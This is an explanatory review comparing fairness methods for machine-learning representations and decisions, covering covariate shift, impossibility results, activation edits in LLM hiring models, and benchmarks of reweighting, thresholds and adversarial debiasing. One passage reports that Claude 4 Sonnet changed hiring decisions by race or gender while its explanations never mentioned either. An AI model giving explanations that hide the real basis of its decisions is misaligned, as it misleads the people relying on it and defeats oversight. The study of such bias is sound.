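Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, studied changes in the inputs of tabular data. On the Adult census records, the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues became less accurate and less fair as the shift increased. The paper also describes a harder case, in which only one group's inputs change, for example women's. A developer with unlabelled new data might train the encoder to give the new men and the new women the same distribution of Z, while training the head on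 the old labelled data. The new women then share a region of Z with the men, but the old women may lie elsewhere. If they do, all the labels in the shared region come from men, and the head applies to the new women a rule learned only from men.

Their remedy still matches the groups on the new data, but adds a term that penalises uncertain predictions there:

old-data loss + λ₁ · average[ e^(−w(x)) · H(Ŷ|x) ] + λ₂ · distance between the groups' representations.

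H(Ŷ|x) is the entropy of the model's prediction. A second network estimates w(x), how common x is in the old population relative to the new one. If x is much more common in the new population, w(x) is small and the entropy gets almost full weight. On four datasets with artificial shifts, Havaldar and colleagues report better combinations of accuracy and equalized odds than the methods they compared with. On Adult, their model had an error rate of about 15% and an equalized odds gap of about 0.075.

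The entropy term rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct. The theorem rules out serious mistakes by assuming that the model never gives the true outcome far too low a probability, which nobody can check without outcomes from the new population. Matching the groups' overall representations also pushes the model towards demographic parity, even though the evaluation used equalized odds. A practical advantage of this marginal invariance is that it doesn't require outcome labels, which a developer would need to align the groups directly within each outcome.

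### Reusing a representation for a new task

If only the task changes, exact marginal invariance still guarantees parity, but equalized odds is harder to preserve. In the health insurance experiment by Madras and colleagues, the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates fell from 0.42 to 0.20 on one new task, but only from 0.51 to 0.44 on another.

The adversary on Z left clearly smaller gaps on new tasks than an adversary that saw only the original prediction and outcome. The latter gave gaps similar to those of an ordinary fairness penalty, which on average did no better than no penalty. Madras and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the input, because otherwise the adversary would have removed everything the original task didn't need. All the patients came from the same dataset, so the experiment tested new tasks but not a new population.

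Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same decision, there must be some man and some woman to whom it gives different decisions. In a population made up of copies of these two people, the parity gap is 100 percentage points.

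Lechner and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from another, after training on 10,000 applicants from the first group and 20,000 from the second. The example is misleading because parity depends on the acceptance rate within each group, not on the groups' sizes. Parity breaks when the mix of applicants within a group changes.

Their other limit applies even when the population stays the same. Suppose a bank wants to predict both repayment, f, and illness, g, from the same representation Z. It wants perfect accuracy to be possible on both tasks and every classifier that uses Z to satisfy equalized odds on both. Perfect accuracy requires Z to determine both f and g, so a malicious user could use g as the decision for the repayment task, or f as the decision for the illness task. Each must therefore have equal error rates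 across groups when used to predict the other.

Let pₐ(f,g) be the share of group a with each combination of outcomes, and assume that all four combinations occur in both groups. Equalized odds on the repayment task requires these ratios to be the same in both groups:

pₐ(1,1) : pₐ(1,0) and pₐ(0,1) : pₐ(0,0).

Equalized odds on the illness task requires the same of

pₐ(1,1) : pₐ(0,1) and pₐ(1,0) : pₐ(0,0).

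Together these ratios fix all four shares, because the shares sum to 1. Both groups must therefore have the same repayment rate and the same illness rate. If either rate differs between the groups, no representation can do everything the bank wants. Lechner and colleagues state the result for any two different outcomes, but there is a trivial exception when one outcome is the opposite of the other, such as repaying and defaulting.

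They conclude that building generally fair representations is "basically a futile effort". This is too strong. The first proof uses an extreme population, and Chen and colleagues show that a small change in the population can cause only a limited parity gap. The second proof requires perfect accuracy on both tasks and equalized odds for every possible classifier, so it doesn't rule out partial improvements like those in the health insurance experiment. *Fair Representation* (2021), by contrast, proves that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness measures when the measures don't conflict, and offers approximate guarantees when they do.

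Lechner and colleagues also explain why so many papers report success. In those papers, the developer has data from the same population used to test fairness and, for equalized odds, also has the task outcomes. A university that receives a ready-made representation can't be sure that next year's applicants will resemble the population the developer had data on.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

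Language models make this problem concrete, because employers use the same model with many different prompts, jobs and résumés. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether an edit computed on one kind of text still works on another. They used four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. The edit works as follows:

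1. Run the model on short synthetic scenarios in which a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement signals race or gender. At each layer, average the model's internal activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
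4. While the model reads a résumé, change every activation v to v − (vᵀu − b)u, so that everyone has the same value along u.

Karvonen and Marks repeated this for race and gender. They used real résumés for information technology jobs, identical except for the signals of race or gender, and prompts that told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below or close to 2 percentage points for all four models. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

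The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. To test a proxy for race, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly white university nearby. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed that preference too, although the edit was derived from scenarios without these college names. This is good evidence that an edit can transfer to new inputs, at least for these models and résumés.

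The edit reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. A cruder edit that set the component along u to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

However, the experiment measured only decisions. Nobody trained a probe on the edited activations to check for leakage, and the edit has no guarantee like LEACE's. It finds u in rescaled coordinates but changes the activations in the original ones, so the groups' averages generally still differ. The résumés also had no recorded outcomes, so the experiment couldn't test equalized odds, and comparing identical résumés doesn't test demographic parity in a real pool of applicants.

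An earlier attempt transferred less well. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved the bias in two smaller models by removing a set of race-related directions, but the edit worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. An employer would therefore need to test an edited model with its own prompts and job descriptions. Reading the model's explanations can't replace this testing, because they may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which an unedited Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision according to the candidate's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

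## How does the penalty compare with other bias mitigation methods?

A developer can make decisions fairer by changing the training data, the training objective or the final decisions, without removing information from the representation Z. Most of these alternatives are simpler than training an adversary. No method consistently wins in benchmarks that compare them, but these benchmarks measure decisions, not what Z reveals about the protected attribute A.

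### The alternatives

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, and resampling does the same by repeating or dropping examples. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women succeeded in a job. If successful women and unsuccessful men each count 1.25 times, and everyone else counts 0.83 times, sex and success become unrelated in the training data.

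A direct gap penalty adds the difference between the groups' average predictions to the training loss. It needs no adversary, because a developer can compute the difference from each batch.

Worst-group training lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group DRO, the best-known version, needs group labels for all the training data. Another version, JTT, trains a model and then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, so it needs group labels only for choosing settings. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists earlier results on the CelebA photographs, where worst-group accuracy was 88.9% for group DRO and 81.1% for JTT. The paper's own ordinary model reached 43.4%.

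Group-specific thresholds change the score each group needs for a positive decision without changing the model. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and women's from 0 to 0.8. A single threshold of 0.6 accepts 40% of men and 25% of women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.48 accepts 40% of both.

| Method | Is A needed to develop it? | Is A needed for each decision? |
|---|---|---|
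| Reweighting or resampling | Yes | No |
| Direct gap penalty | Yes | No |
| Worst-group training | Yes, though sometimes only for tuning | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on Z | Usually | Only if the encoder takes A as an input |

The last column often determines the choice of method. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that requiring someone's sensitive information for every prediction raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. Using that information can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

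### Is there a best method?

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that change the training objective, using 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets with the same data preparation throughout. Only one of them, LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, penalises information about A in Z. The others act on predictions: three direct gap penalties, a mutual information penalty called Prejudice Remover, a penalty on the kernel measure HSIC, and adversarial debiasing, where the adversary receives only the model's output.

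HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although it did worse on images. For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably produced a smaller gap. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, and its results varied so widely that Han and colleagues called it hard to control. LAFTR also uses an adversary, but its fairness was the most stable during training, so not all adversarial methods are unstable.

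HSIC's lead depended on the training settings. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reran seven of the methods with the same code on seven tabular datasets, but also varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture. On the Adult census records, Prejudice Remover and a direct parity penalty matched or beat HSIC under some settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while LAFTR and adversarial debiasing still gave good fairness scores.

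When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best combinations of accuracy and fairness, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. This supports their main point that comparing methods at a single setting can make one look better than the others when it isn't. But they also chose among random seeds, so an unstable method could look competitive because of a few lucky runs.

Developers can choose between similar methods on other grounds, such as training time and consistency. On a census income task, training took about 7 minutes with no penalty or a direct parity penalty, 8 with adversarial debiasing, and 10 with HSIC or LAFTR. On Adult, the share of people whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy was 17% for ordinary training, 28% for HSIC, 32% for LAFTR and 47% for adversarial debiasing. An applicant's result may therefore depend heavily on which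 run the developer kept.

No method was consistently best across a larger set of datasets either. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, and paired each dataset with one or more protected attributes to create 136 scenarios. They trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario with five random seeds, for a total of 5,440 models. Many of the methods changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. Adversarial debiasing, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and a method called grid search tended to rank well, but their positions varied greatly between scenarios. Adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but lost a lot of accuracy, and the prototype method sometimes failed to produce a usable model. The total works out to one model per method, scenario and seed,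 so these rankings don't show how each method would perform at other penalty weights.

### The case for thresholds

The strongest result for a simple method, thresholding, comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets and measured accuracy and equalized odds. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholding because researchers made it satisfy equalized odds exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and because they compared methods built on models of different quality.

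Cruz and Hardt corrected both problems as follows:

1. Take every trained model, including the fair ones, and choose the thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness.
2. Pick the single most accurate model that results.
3. For each permitted equalized odds gap, find the group-specific thresholds that give that model the highest accuracy.
4. Compare these results with all the original models.

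The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, applying the best thresholds to them gives a classifier close to the best possible fair one.

The comparison included the prototype method, which achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy, but it included no adversarial method or mutual information penalty. It covered only tabular data, where standard models probably produce nearly optimal scores. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model in step 2 had been trained with a fairness method, so ordinary training followed by thresholds wasn't always best.

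Thresholds also do badly when the user needs a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods, seven definitions of fairness and three ways of defining groups. On a task about public health insurance, the untreated model had an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUC of 81.2%. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds kept accuracy between 77.5% and 78.9% under the parity limits, but lowered AUC to 68–70%. A doctor or loan officer who wants to rank people would lose much of the information in the model's scores.

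### Results on medical images

Penalties on Z have a better chance against worst-group training on images, where neural networks already have to learn a representation. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, compared six fairness methods on 3,300 retinal images and 82,282 chest X-rays, with six random seeds. Their disparity measure is

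1 − ½ · (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR),

with the lowest and highest rates taken across groups. The table averages it over age, race and sex:

| Method | Disparity, retina | AUC change, retina | Disparity, X-rays | AUC change, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| FairBatch (resampling) | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
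| JTT | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| FaMI (mutual information) | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Among the five existing methods, FaMI had the smallest disparity on the retinal images but only the fourth smallest on the X-rays. Most of the standard errors are around 0.05, so the order means little. FaMI's loss of AUC is clearer, since it was the largest or joint largest on both datasets. Gradient reversal did about as well on disparity as the alternatives and lost less AUC. Kurian and colleagues' own method ranked first on both datasets, as one would expect in the paper that introduced it.

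### Does adversarial debiasing work on Adult?

The least favourable figures for adversarial debiasing come from Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on predictions. They tested several methods on Adult with gender as the protected attribute. The gaps are in percentage points, with standard deviations:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True-positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
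| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Direct parity penalty | 82.4% | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |

In the reported results, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the average parity gap. The large standard deviation is believable, because Han and colleagues found the same instability. The average is a poor guide to what the method can do, because it comes from one dataset and researchers who propose a competing method have little incentive to tune an adversary well. Zhao and Gordon's adversary removed most of the parity gap on the same dataset.

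Liu and colleagues' figures for their own method also conflict with each other. They say their main experiments used a kernel bandwidth of about 10, but their test of different bandwidths gives a parity gap of 20.27 points at that value, worse than with no penalty. At a bandwidth of 1, accuracy is 84.7% in one table and 24.8% in another. These conflicts are a reason not to rely on the paper for a ranking, though they don't show that the adversarial result is wrong.

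Adversarial debiasing did close the gap on Adult in another study. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, compared it with an adjuster, a second model that corrects the predictions of a finished one. The adjuster's training loss is

(distance from the original predictions) + λ · (fairness penalty),

where the penalty comes from an adversary that tries to predict A from the corrected predictions. The adjuster doesn't need the true outcomes, and it can work on a model whose internals are secret. Because it computes its corrections from the input features, it needs A for each decision only if A is one of them.

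Eberhard and colleagues used 50 random seeds with five-fold cross-validation. They chose penalty weights that brought the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates close to 1:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, adversarial debiasing | Accuracy, adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| COMPAS | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| German credit | 70.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.05 for both methods on all three datasets. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity, although the paper calls it equalized odds. The match on German credit is weak evidence, because about 70% of people in the dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about as accurate and also have a ratio of 1. The original model on Adult was poor too, since it gave almost no women a positive prediction. The COMPAS result is more convincing, and it suggests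 that an organisation with one task can correct its predictions after training instead of retraining the whole model against an adversary.

### Why the rankings change

Datasets differ in how much bias there is to remove. In one set of census records, Han and colleagues found a racial parity gap of only 1.35 ± 1.17 points before any treatment, so almost any method would appear to succeed there. Dataset size also matters. HSIC compares pairs of people within a batch, and Ganesh and colleagues found it less impressive on COMPAS and German credit, which are small datasets trained in small batches. They attribute LAFTR's unusually good results on COMPAS to its small number of input features, but Han and colleagues list 405 features for COMPAS and only 101 for Adult.

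Changing the fairness measure can reverse the ranking of methods. In Liu and colleagues' table, the direct parity penalty has the smallest parity gap and the largest gap in true-positive rates. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the audit of models that predict students' answers, used the area between the groups' ROC curves to measure how differently a model ranks the members of each group. Reweighting and adversarial training changed this area by at most 0.0015, except in one case where the adversary also reduced AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. Neither method directly targets this measure, so the result doesn't show that they would fail to equalise acceptance rates.

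Measured accuracy also depends on which labels the models are tested against. Defrance and colleagues used data on 856 pupils that included both people's predictions of how each pupil would do and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the predictions but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the predictions did worse on the actual results.

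Random variation between training runs can also make one method look fairer than another. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the parity gap of each has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. With five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points, so one method will often appear to be 2 points fairer. In the student audit, changing the training seed moved the fairness measure by up to about 0.003, twice the largest effect of either method apart from the one exception.

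### When a penalty on Z is worth the trouble

The alternatives can't replace a penalty on Z when a developer releases the representation to others. Thresholds and gap penalties control one model's decisions, and a recipient of Z can train another model without them. Reweighting can break the link between A and one outcome, but it doesn't stop Z from revealing A. The benchmarks can't show which penalty is best for this purpose because none of them tested Z with new classifiers. Cerrato and colleagues ran that test and found that methods whose decisions were about equally fair differed widely in leakage. A developer who plans to release Z should therefore choose a method by leakage tests or a certificate.

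In the X-ray comparison by Yang and colleagues, gradient reversal did best on average, which also modestly supports the penalty when a hospital will use an image model on patients unlike those in the training data.

For one organisation with one task, a simpler method will usually do. If it may use A when making each decision and wants equalized odds, group-specific thresholds are the obvious starting point, at least on tabular data. If it can't use A then, a direct penalty on the gap in the relevant fairness measure takes less compute to train and is easier to control than an adversary. If it bought the model, it can try an adjuster. If it wants to miss fewer cancers in the group where the model performs worst, worst-group training addresses that more directly than making the groups indistinguishable.
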